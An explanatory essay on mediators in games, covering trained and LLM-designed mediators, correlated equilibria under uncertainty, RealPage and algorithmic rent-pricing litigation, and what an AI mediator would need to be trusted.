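In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet studied voluntary commitments of this kind in two-player games where each player's commitment can depend on the other's. Their commitment folk theorem shows that such commitments can sustain any payoffs that a lottery over the game's outcomes can produce, provided each player gets at least the payoff the other could hold them down to.

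That includes very unequal deals. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the mediator could have both players cooperate 60% of the time and only Row cooperate the other 40%. Row's expected payoff would be 1.2 and Column's would be 2.4. Row would still delegate, because if Row refused, the mediator would defect on Column's behalf, leaving Row with at most 1.

### Training a mediator

A designer can write the mediator's plan by hand for a small game, but Ivanov and colleagues wanted mediators for games in which nobody knows the best plan in advance. They trained a mediator and the players together by reinforcement learning, in which programs adjust their behaviour by trial and error to raise their rewards. Each player learns to maximize only its own reward. The mediator learns a separate policy for every group of players that might delegate to it, with the basic goal of maximizing that group's total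 reward.

This goal is enough in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. The trained players cooperated less than 1% of the time without a mediator, but when they had one, each delegated to it about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate about 98% of the time when both players delegated and about 1% of the time when only one did, which closely matches the plan in the table above.

In other games, a mediator that maximizes only the players' total payoff fails in two ways. First, it may sacrifice a player who delegated to it. Ivanov and colleagues tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. The second player can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first player 5 and the second 0. Because 5 is more than the total of 4 from cooperation, the mediator learned to choose the sacrifice in most cases. The second player then almost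 never delegated, and both players went back to defecting.

The second failure is free riding. Suppose three players can each keep a unit or contribute it to a fund, which doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all three. Compared with nobody contributing, each player gains 1 if all contribute. If only two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. A mediator that maximizes the total for its group will contribute on behalf of any two players who delegate, so the third does better by staying out.

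### Two constraints

Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two constraints to the mediator's goal.

- **Incentive compatibility:** a player who delegates must expect at least as much as they would get by staying out.
- **Encouragement:** a player who stays out must expect no more than they would get by delegating.

Both apply on average over the groups that might form, because players decide whether to delegate before they know who else will.

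The training method turns each constraint into an adjustable weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier. When the mediator chooses a move for player i, it tries to maximize

(sum of rewards in the group) + λᵢ · (reward of i) − Σ μⱼ · (reward of j),

where the last sum runs over the players j outside the group. The mediator also learns to estimate what each player would get inside and outside the group. If player i would do better outside, λᵢ rises and the mediator gives more weight to i's interests. If an outsider j is doing better than it would inside, μⱼ rises and the mediator makes staying out less attractive. The weights fall again once delegating is the better choice.

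In the three-player game, the ideal mediator always contributes when all three players delegate, but only 75% of the time when two do. A player who stays out then expects a reward of 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as from delegating. The trained mediator came close, contributing 77% of the time when two players delegated. The table gives the average reward, on a scale where 0 is the reward when nobody contributes and 1 is the reward when everybody does.

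| Number of players | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The constraints also solved the sacrifice problem. The best plan that satisfies them mixes mutual cooperation and sacrifice equally, for an expected total of 4.5. The trained mediator chose cooperation 60% of the time and sacrifice 40%, both players delegated at least 98% of the time, and the total was about 4.35. But the constraints don't ensure a fair division. Under the best plan, the first player expects 3.5 and the second expects 1, which is what it would get if both defected.

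### How long players hand over control

In games with several rounds, the designer must also decide how long delegation lasts, which Ivanov and colleagues call the commitment window. Suppose that, compared with mutual defection, mutual cooperation lowers the first player's payoff by 1 in round one and raises it by 2 in round two. If players choose whether to delegate in each round separately, the first player won't delegate in round one. If they choose once for both rounds, delegating brings a net gain of 1. The trained first player delegated in round one about 1% of the time when choosing each round and 99% when choosing once.

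A longer commitment period gives the mediator more power, because it only has to leave players better off on average over the whole period, but it also keeps players with a bad mediator for longer. In a ten-round version of the contribution game with three players, a mediator with both constraints achieved an average reward of 0.48 when players could leave after every round and 0.99 when they committed to all ten. Without the constraints, the rewards were 0.15 and 0.96.

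Ivanov and colleagues ran these experiments on small games where they already knew the best plan, so they could check what the mediator had learned. They leave larger environments and protection against groups that deviate together for later work.

### A mediator that doesn't punish

Delegating to the mediator for Chicken described above is risky. If one driver delegates and the other dares, they crash and the delegator gets 0, when swerving would have earned 2. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021) argue in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* that this is a general weakness of mediators that use delegators to punish players who don't delegate. On a restaurant-booking platform, for example, such a mediator might respond to one person's refusal by sending all its users to the restaurant that person chose, where most of them wouldn't get a table.

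Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, never makes a delegator worse off. It works in three steps:

1. Every player names an action and says whether they want to delegate.
2. The mediator works out what each player would get if everyone simply played the action they named.
3. It then looks for actions for the delegators that raise their total payoff without giving any of them less than in step 2. The other players' actions stay as they are.

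In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both name "defect" and delegate would get 1 each in step 2. The mediator therefore makes both cooperate, and they get 2 each. If one delegator names "cooperate" and the other names "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because any change would hurt the defector. Players therefore do best to name "defect" and delegate. With two players, delegating an action is at least as good as taking it oneself.

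The guarantee doesn't extend to larger groups. In the three-player contribution game, if two players name "keep" and delegate, the Pareto mediator contributes for both, since each gains 1/3. The third player gets 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by naming "keep" and joining, so it free rides, as it did with the trained mediator that had no constraints. A mediator that doesn't punish free riding can't prevent it.

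McAleer and colleagues think the behaviour of players who are still learning matters more than what happens in equilibrium. They tested both kinds of mediator in Cleanup, a computer game in which two players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. At the start of each episode, the players could delegate all their later moves to the mediator. The players learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and earned much more than without one. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator. While they were experimenting, one usually delegated without the other, and the resulting punishment left both with low rewards.

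In another experiment, simulated diners chose among 300 restaurants, and the mediator predicted their tastes from Yelp reviews. When the predictions were accurate, the Pareto mediator did almost as well as a planner who could assign everyone a table. When private tastes mattered more than the predictions, it did much better than the planner, because diners it served badly could stop delegating, while the planner kept sending people to restaurants they disliked.

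### Paying learners to reach an equilibrium

A mediator may also be able to pay the players, and with unlimited money it could buy any outcome. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) ask how little it can spend when the same game is played many times. They assume only that the players have no regret in the long run, meaning that no single fixed strategy would have earned them noticeably more per round. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

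Suppose the mediator wants Row to dare and Column to swerve in Chicken, where payoffs range from 0 to 7. It promises each driver a small bonus for taking the target action, plus 7 in any round when the other driver doesn't take theirs. If Column dares, Row now gets at least 7 by daring and 2 by swerving. If Column swerves, Row gets at least 7 by daring and 6 by swerving. The same reasoning makes swerving better for Column. Each driver therefore prefers the target action whatever the other does, and learns to take it. Once both do, the mediator pays only the small bonuses.

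A larger bonus makes departures from the target rarer but increases what the mediator pays when players follow it. Let ε be a bound on the players' average regret per round, and α the bonus, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A player loses at least α by departing from the target, so departures occur in at most about ε/α of the rounds. The mediator's average payment is then at most about α + ε/α, and this bound is smallest when α is the square root of ε. With typical algorithms, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so both become ten times smaller when the game is played for 10,000 times as many rounds.

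The average payment can shrink to zero, but the total must eventually exceed any fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which players can coordinate on A or B and the mediator wants B. The players keep choosing A unless the mediator's offers make that unstable. When the offers do, the players choose actions that earn them more than 1/2 in payments, and later return to A. With a total budget of 100, this can happen fewer than 200 times. The players' regret is low enough for them to count as no-regret learners, yet they choose A in all but a limited number of rounds.

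Payments that fade away can lead players only to outcomes that are stable without them. They can't sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would need a payment of at least 1 in every round. But if the mediator can also give private advice, it can steer players to any correlated or communication equilibrium, including the best lottery for Chicken. This fills a gap left by the revelation principle, which doesn't ensure that players reach the intended equilibrium.

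Steering players is harder in games with several moves. If the mediator sees only the moves players make, and not what they would have done in other situations, no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough for every game. The largest payment it can offer must grow with the number of rounds, although the average payment still shrinks. If the mediator sees the players' full strategies, it doesn't need to know the best equilibrium in advance. Zhang and colleagues' method computes the equilibrium while steering players towards it, though somewhat more slowly.

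### Language models that design their own mediators

So far, someone else has designed the mediator. Tewolde and colleagues let language models do it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, which they count as six models. They told each model to maximize its own points and matched it with every other model, and with itself, in four dilemmas:

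- the prisoner's dilemma above
- a three-player contribution game in which the fund multiplies contributions by 1.5
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other (if the numbers match, both simply get that number)
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns

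In the mediation condition, each model proposed a mediator by specifying what the mediator would do for every possible number of delegators. The models then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each model chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or play for itself.

The other conditions let players repeat the game with the same partner, play changing partners whose records they can see, or sign contracts. A contract sets payments between players based on their actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector might have to pay a cooperator 2. A player would then get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other player did.

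Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts, long enough repetition and detailed enough records can all sustain any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium. The proof for mediation covers the proposals and the vote. In practice, the results differed widely. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Condition | Average with all models equally common | Average after selection |
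|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Records of partners and their past partners | 0.23 | Not applicable |
| Records of partners only | 0.32 | Not applicable |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a 1,000-step simulation in which models that earned more became more common, as if users were switching to the better performers. Mediation reached 1.00 because the models that used it badly nearly disappeared, not because any model learned. Without a mechanism, the same selection process removed the most cooperative models and made the outcome worse.

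Before selection, mediation worked best in the prisoner's dilemma, where it achieved 83% of the possible gain, and worst in the three-player contribution game, at 47%. Tewolde and colleagues counted a proposed mediator as successful if it would make everyone cooperate when all delegated, and if nobody could then gain by refusing to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 11–20% of proposals failed this test. The success rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the contribution game, so roughly a third or more failed there. GPT-4o accounted for many of the failures in both of these games, as did Qwen in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2 in the contribution game.

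One good proposal was often enough, because the models could vote for it. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time, though mediators in the contribution game did less well. The bigger problem was that GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was best but randomized anyway to remain unpredictable. Under mediation it scored 0.24, compared with 0.85–0.87 for Claude and both versions of Gemini. Contracts did better before selection largely because the weaker models accepted them more reliably.

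Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these rates don't describe current models. Most of the failures came from the weaker models, which suggests that stronger models would design and use mediators more reliably. The experiment also gave the models complete information about payoffs and a mediator that always followed its plan.

### Advice when payoffs are uncertain

In many settings, players won't let the mediator act for them, so it can only advise them. It then needs to know their payoffs, or it may recommend actions they would rather not take. It could ask them, but they may be unwilling to say, or their payoffs may change too fast to report.

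Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, propose adding a margin for error. The mediator estimates how much a player gains by obeying each recommendation, and the error in this estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In a chance-constrained correlated equilibrium, obeying must be the better choice with at least a chosen probability. For a probability of 90%, the estimated gain must be at least 1.28σ. Linear programming can still find the best lottery.

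The best lottery for Chicken has no margin, because a driver told to swerve is indifferent between obeying and disobeying. With any uncertainty of this kind, that driver would disobey half the time. If σ is 0.2, the gain from obeying must be at least 0.26. The mediator can do this by raising the probability of each unequal outcome from 0.25 to about 0.295, which lowers each driver's expected payoff from 5.25 to about 5.11. If σ is above 0.78, no lottery meets the 90% standard, because a driver told to dare gains at most 1 by obeying.

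A higher confidence level therefore makes obedience more likely but rules out some of the better lotteries. In numerical experiments, Im and colleagues found that their method reduced the cost of the actual outcomes by up to 35%, with the largest gains at intermediate confidence levels. They also show that the value of better information about a player's payoff depends on the product of three things: how uncertain the payoff is, how often the mediator makes the relevant recommendation, and how much the outcome would improve if the condition for obeying it were slightly looser.

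The same researchers apply the idea to queues at busy airports, where a coordinator limits how many aircraft may leave their gates, but each airline decides which of its own aircraft go first. The coordinator doesn't know what a delay to each flight would cost the airline. In Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026), *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria*, the coordinator privately recommends to each airline every four minutes which of its aircraft should go.

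In simulations of one hour at an airport with two runways and five airlines, recommendations reduced the total cost of delays by about 7–9% compared with a first-come-first-served rule when the coordinator knew the airlines' costs exactly. The reduction was somewhat smaller when the coordinator was uncertain about the costs. In separate tests with uncertain costs, at least one airline disobeyed in 10–20% of trials if the coordinator ignored the uncertainty. Disobedience almost disappeared when the coordinator accounted for it at a 90% confidence level, using a simplified method of calculation. But when the uncertainty was very large, ignoring it sometimes led to less delay, because the coordinator could recommend better plans and airlines often followed them.

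The simplified method was necessary because the number of possible plans doubles with each additional aircraft. Once nine aircraft were waiting, finding the best lottery took longer than the four minutes available. The simplified method considers only lotteries over Nash equilibria in which nobody randomizes, and it stayed within the limit with 14 aircraft. In Chicken, however, it would allow only lotteries over the two unequal outcomes and would miss the whole gain from private advice.

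## Shared pricing software as a mediator among competitors

So far, a better mediator has meant higher payoffs for the players. When the players are rival sellers, their customers may pay for those gains. Two firms bidding for a contract face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Both profit if both ask a high price, but each can win the whole contract by asking slightly less. The temptation to undercut keeps prices down for buyers, so a mediator that removes it harms them.

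### Secret bids and visible cheating

In *Mediated Collusion*, Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2024) study a mediator that privately recommends a bid to each firm and can penalize firms that disobey, for example by giving them less business later. They find that this mediator helps a cartel only if enough information about the bids becomes known.

In a small example, two firms can each do a job at no cost, and the buyer will pay up to 100. The lower bid wins, and a coin toss settles ties. A firm caught disobeying the cartel's plan loses 10.

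If the firms simply agree on a price, the highest price they can sustain is 20. Each then expects 10, and a firm that bids slightly less also gets 10, which is 20 minus the penalty. At any higher price, a firm would gain by undercutting.

A mediator can do better by keeping each firm unsure of the other's bid.

| Firm 1 hears | Firm 2 hears | Probability | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1/2 | 30 |
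| 20 | 30 | 1/4 | 20 |
| 30 | 20 | 1/4 | 20 |

The average price is now 25. Suppose the buyer publishes every bid, so the mediator can detect any disobedience. A firm that hears "30" thinks its rival heard the same with probability 2/3, and expects 10 from obeying. Bidding just under 30 would win two times in three, and bidding just under 20 would always win, but either would earn an average of about 20 minus the penalty, which is no better than obeying. A firm that hears "20" gets 20 from obeying, and bidding just under 30 would earn it about 30 minus the penalty, which is also no better. Both firms are therefore willing to obey. The odds are the same as in the best lottery for Chicken.

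Now suppose the buyer publishes only the winning bid. A firm told to bid 30 can bid just under 30 at less risk, because if its rival was told to bid 20, the rival wins as planned and nobody notices the attempt. The firm pays the penalty only when it wins, so it expects 2/3 × (30 − 10), or about 13.3, from undercutting, and it disobeys.

No cleverer scheme avoids this problem. Let M be the highest price the buyer ever pays and x the penalty. A firm told to bid M or more could bid just under M instead. It would win whenever the buyer would have paid M, and would face the penalty only then, so it would get M − x. If both firms obey, they share M between them. Both are willing to obey only if 2(M − x) ≤ M, so M can't exceed 2x, a price the firms could reach without a mediator. If the mediator has no power to punish (x = 0), it can't raise the price above cost at all.

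When all bids are public, the mediator can use more than two prices. One construction in the supplement to *Mediated Collusion* spreads prices over a continuous range that starts at twice the penalty. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner fitted a related model to the bids of a real cartel, which chose the winner of each auction in advance. In their model, a cartel earns more if the chosen winner randomizes its bid and keeps it secret from the other members. They estimate that this randomization may raise profits by about 56%.

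These results mean that public buyers face a tradeoff when deciding whether to publish every bid. Doing so helps outsiders check that an auction was fair, but it also makes it easier for a cartel's mediator to see whether the bidders followed its instructions.

### A human precedent

Several cartels in the chemical industry hired a mediator, the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand. According to Sugaya's *The Characterization of the Limit Correlated Equilibrium Payoff Set with General Monitoring*, the firm organized meetings, distributed the agreed market shares, collected and verified sales data, calculated who had deviated from the agreement, calmed disputes and changed the arrangement when necessary. Verification matters because a cartel member that has sold more than its share has a reason to underreport its sales.

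AC-Treuhand argued that the ban on cartels didn't apply to it because it sold no chemicals. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2015. Under EU law, a firm that knowingly helps a cartel function can be liable even if it does no business in the affected market.

### RealPage's software, function by function

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants began suing it in 2022 after a ProPublica investigation, and the US Justice Department sued in 2024. By RealPage's own figures, its products priced about a tenth of all rental homes in US metropolitan areas.

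The Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice* gives the critics' account, in which the software collects occupancy rates, lease renewals, discounts and the rents that other participating landlords charge, and recommends a rent for each apartment. Landlords in the same city receive recommendations based on the same data without contacting each other. RealPage says the software first uses a building's own rents and vacancies to determine whether its rent should go up or down, and uses pooled, anonymized data only to determine by how much.

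The government's complaint also alleged that RealPage monitored how often landlords accepted its recommendations, encouraged them to accept automatically, and made it harder to decline. The table compares these allegations with a mediator's jobs.

| Mediator's job | Alleged feature | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collect private information | Landlords share nonpublic rents and occupancy | The data come from business records, so landlords have less opportunity to lie |
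| Draw a joint plan | One program prices competing buildings | The program calculates prices and has no need of a secret lottery |
| Advise each player privately | A rent for each apartment | Landlords advertise many of their rents, so rivals soon see them |
| Notice disobedience | RealPage tracks acceptance | Landlords may have good local reasons to decline |
| Punish disobedience | RealPage's advisers press landlords to comply | Pressure isn't a fine, and landlords can stop using the software |
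| Act for the players | Automatic acceptance | Landlords can turn it off or override a price |

AC-Treuhand matches the model more closely than RealPage does, because its clients knew they were in a cartel and had agreed on market shares. The comparison with RealPage is weakest on punishment. If the recommended rents were above the competitive level, each landlord would gain by charging a little less, and a mediator without penalties couldn't stop them.

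High acceptance rates therefore need another explanation. The recommendations may be each landlord's own best price, based on better information than the landlord had before. Landlords may accept the recommendations without checking whether they could do better, which is closer to delegation than to taking advice. Or they may expect rivals to respond to undercutting by lowering their own rents later.

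In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test whether rents reflect better information or collusion. Bayes correlated equilibrium covers every outcome that could arise in a single round of competition, whatever the players had learned. They work out what landlords' costs would have to be for the observed rents to be such an outcome. If those costs are implausible, better information alone can't explain the rents, which must also depend on some threat of later punishment. The draft calls the use of sharper information without such a threat a "gray zone".

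### What a software developer wants

Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, found in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022) that a developer selling pricing software to competitors does not necessarily want them all to charge high prices. In his model, a developer designs an algorithm that adjusts prices to changes in demand, and firms decide independently whether to buy it. The developer's income depends on how much more a firm earns with the algorithm than without it.

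Suppose two landlords earn 10 each without the software. If both used a program that kept rents high, each would earn 12, but a landlord who did not use it and undercut the other would earn 13. Neither would pay for that program, because each would rather free ride, as in the contribution games of the previous section. A program that only tracked demand better might raise a user's earnings to 11 and leave a non-user with 10, so the developer could charge up to 1 for it.

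Harrington concludes that outsourcing doesn't make pricing less competitive on average, but makes prices follow demand more closely. In his model, this still leaves consumers worse off, and more so when the firms' products are close substitutes.

An example with one seller, no costs and no limit on supply shows how this can happen. Customers buy 10 − p units at price p in a weak month and 14 − p in a strong one, and the two are equally likely. A seller who must set one price charges 6. A seller who can adjust charges 5 in weak months and 7 in strong ones. The average price is still 6, but average profit rises from 36 to 37. Customers' average gain (what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay) falls from 20 to 18.5, because they get the lower price when they want to buy little and pay the higher price when they want to buy a lot.

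The conclusion about competition depends on firms buying the software independently. If they agree to adopt it together, or the developer can punish firms that stay out, the free-riding problem no longer protects customers. Apartments differ from the example because supply is fixed in the short run, and a quick rent cut in a recession can fill homes that would have stood empty.

### What happened to rents

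The most detailed evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). The paper combines data on annual rents and occupancy in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 with hand-collected records of which management companies had adopted pricing software. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used the software.

Their difficulty is that better information and coordination can look alike. Both can raise rents in a boom. But the two explanations differ in other respects:

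| | Better information, falling demand | Better information, rising demand | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users compared with non-users in the same market** | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Same or higher rents, emptier buildings |
| **Users in areas where more buildings have the software** | Rents and occupancy both lower | Rents and occupancy both higher | Higher rents, lower occupancy |

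In the recession of 2008–2010, landlords who used the pricing software charged less than similar landlords without it and filled more apartments. Coordination can't explain this, so the software helped them respond to the market. During the recovery of 2014–2016, landlords with the software charged more than those without it and had more vacancies.

The comparison between neighbourhoods also suggests coordination. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. The share of buildings using a competing program made no clear difference. However, unusually high costs in the neighbourhoods where the software was common could have produced the same pattern.

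Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings, and used the results to test whether landlords maximize their own profit or their joint profit. Each hypothesis implies a different cost for the same apartment. If the rent is $1,500 and a landlord maximizing only their own profit would add $400 to cost, the cost must be $1,100. If landlords maximizing joint profit would add $425, it must be $1,075. Under the correct hypothesis, the implied costs should be unrelated to things that affect only markups, such as the number of similar buildings nearby. By this standard, joint profit maximization fitted better among users of the same program, but not across the two leading programs. RealPage bought the second program in 2017, and the test was inconclusive for the period after that.

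The February 2026 paper estimates that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month in 4.2 million apartments. That comes to about $1.3 billion a year, although the paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion. In slides dated six days later, Calder-Wang and Kim put the increase at $53 a month. The average rent in their ten cities was $1,431, so the two estimates are about 2% and 4% of rent. One possible reason for such differences is that the result depends heavily on how readily renters move, since landlords can charge larger markups when renters are less mobile. In a 2024 version, a building that raised its rent by 1% would lose 4.8% of its renters, compared with 3.3% in the slides.

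The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gave a higher figure, about $70 a month. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows that the calculation took its measures of renters' behaviour from Calder-Wang and Kim, so the figure isn't independent evidence. The calculation also assumed that users of the software coordinated, without testing whether they did.

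Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol offer a more favourable reading, which Managerial Econ (2026) summarizes. They argue that sharing occupancy data lets landlords compete over the apartments that are vacant instead of setting rents for average conditions. In an article for PYMNTS, they also argue that landlords gain little from colluding when their buildings are nearly full. A building with only five of its 100 apartments empty can't take in many renters who leave a more expensive rival. The rival therefore loses little business by raising its rent alone, and gains little more from coordinating. This could explain why the $25 estimate is small, but a small gain from coordination is not evidence that landlords didn't coordinate.

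Calder-Wang and Kim never saw the software's code. They say their test identifies prices consistent with joint profit maximization but can't establish how those prices arose or whether anyone broke the law.

### From prices to liability

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. US law doesn't forbid high prices, or even prices that competitors raise in parallel, so plaintiffs have to show an agreement. Lawyers describe a cartel run through a middleman as a hub and spokes, where the middleman is the hub and its separate contracts with the competitors are the spokes. Plaintiffs who allege price fixing among the competitors must also show a rim, which is an understanding among the competitors themselves.

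In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organized a conspiracy among publishers to raise the price of e-books. In August 2025, another appeals court decided *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other, and argued that the licences themselves restrained trade. The court disagreed. The hotels remained free to reject the software's recommendations, and the guests didn't claim that it passed confidential information between the hotels.

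The RealPage cases differ because the plaintiffs alleged that landlords pooled nonpublic data. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee allowed the renters' main case to proceed, but under the rule of reason, under which a court weighs the harm to competition against any benefits. A year later, a federal judge in Washington state applied the stricter rule for price fixing, under which plaintiffs don't have to prove harm to competition, to similar claims against landlords who used software from Yardi, a competitor of RealPage. The legal standard for shared pricing software is therefore unsettled.

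### The settlements and the remaining cases

RealPage and the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. It contains these main limits:

- When it recommends rents, the software may not use competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive data.
- RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and may not use active leases.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
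- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases or align competitors' prices.
- It must stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and may not discuss pricing strategies or trends based on nonpublic data at its meetings with landlords.

A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Its lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

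MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), published on 18 May, calls the court's approval "final" in the headline and "preliminary" in the summary. Final approval seems more likely, because settlements of this kind have a public comment period followed by a single judgment, while preliminary approval is a normal step in class actions.

The renters' class action ended separately. Citing a filing of 15 October, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the Tennessee court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, the same court allowed the attorneys general of the District of Columbia and four states to seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents whom the class action covers.

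The District's own case, filed in 2023, is still pending. Two large landlords agreed in September 2026 to pay $9.3 million to settle (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case*). The remaining claims were due to go to trial on 29 March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. In North Carolina, several states are contesting RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The federal case and the main class action both settled, so neither produced a verdict on whether the software fixed prices.

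A lawsuit over air fares may test a case with fewer of a mediator's features, because its central allegation concerns an exchange of information rather than a program that recommends fares. In November 2026, ticket buyers sued Delta, United, American, Alaska, JetBlue and Southwest in Seattle. They claim that the airlines kept fares high by sharing private pricing information through a data hub run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, according to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*. A lawyer for the passengers estimates that they paid 10–20% too much (MyNorthwest, *‘We’re estimating between 10 and 20%’*, 2026), but no court has tested that estimate.

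### Whether limits on data are enough

The federal settlement focuses on nonpublic data, which critics think is too narrow. The theory partly supports them, because the mediator in Chicken raised the drivers' payoffs without knowing anything they didn't. Likewise, a program that had only advertised rents could estimate demand and recommend the rents that maximize landlords' joint profit. Removing private data would make its estimates less accurate but wouldn't change its goal. The settlement partly addresses this by banning features that align prices, but a program can pursue joint profit without a separate feature for it.

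California and New York went further in October 2025, passing laws that cover the use of public as well as nonpublic data. California's law applies to pricing algorithms that use competitors' data. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids pressuring another business to adopt the algorithm's prices. New York's law applies to rental housing and restricts software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. RealPage challenged the New York law in federal court as a violation of free speech. Cities including San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have also acted against rent-setting software.

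McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law doesn't adequately cover RealPage's scheme, but wants new laws to target only the features that make such schemes harmful. Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, agree that the effect on consumers depends on a program's data and goals. They object that vague laws that differ from place to place leave companies unsure what is legal. A landlord who checks advertised rents by hand is doing ordinary market research, and a broad law has to specify when software that does the same becomes a coordinator.

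A program's goal is harder to regulate than its data. An inspector can check which files a program reads, but a model trained to raise revenue may contain no line of code that refers to joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that tests like theirs could help authorities decide when to demand access to an algorithm. With that access, an inspector could change a rival's rent in the input and see whether the program recommends what is best for one landlord or for all its clients together.

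## What an AI system would need to be a trusted mediator

Players who use an AI system as a mediator depend on it to keep their secrets and make random draws fairly, but they can't easily check what it aims for. A mediator's jobs imply eight requirements for such a system.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment to a known rule** | Players can't tell whether honesty and obedience pay | Partly met: hardware can prove which program ran, but not how a language model will judge a new case |
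| **True randomness** | Players predict each other's advice and stop following it | Met if ordinary code makes the draw |
| **Confidentiality** | A player who learns the other's advice exploits it | Partly met, in tests on small models |
| **No stake in the outcome** | The mediator steers players towards what it gains from | Studied in theory, untested for AI mediators |
| **Resistance to manipulation** | Players gain from false or persuasive reports | Partly met for attempts to extract secrets, untested for attempts to sway advice |
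| **Proof that all this holds** | Agents hold back, or trust a fake | Partly met: proofs exist, but agents respond to them erratically |
| **Freedom to decline** | Players are stuck with a bad mediator | Met by design if players keep another way to play |
| **Regard for outsiders** | The mediator helps its clients at others' expense | Barely tested |

### What an AI adds to a protocol

Secure multiparty computation can replace a mediator only if someone can write the mediator's task as an exact function. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a task that nobody can write this way. Two research groups want to know whether their projects overlap without revealing their plans. No formula defines "overlap" between two written descriptions, but a language model can take both as input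 and output yes or no.

Proofs about single facts have a similar limit. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and gets proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel. The proof is valid, but the item is an elephant, and the buyer didn't think to ask about its diet. An AI agent that can examine the whole item can work out which questions matter.

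An AI can also suggest deals that the parties have missed. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators proposed trade-offs more often than human mediators. Sellers gained more with an AI mediator when the two sides' interests left room for such deals, although the experiment doesn't establish that the proposals caused the gain.

### Sealing the model

Shumailov and colleagues propose a Trusted Capable Model Environment, in which the parties agree on a model, a prompt, the inputs the model may receive and the outputs it may give. If two people wanted to learn which of them is richer, for example, the model would receive two numbers and could answer only "first" or "second". The model keeps no memory of the task, information moves only along agreed paths, and the parties can verify all of this.

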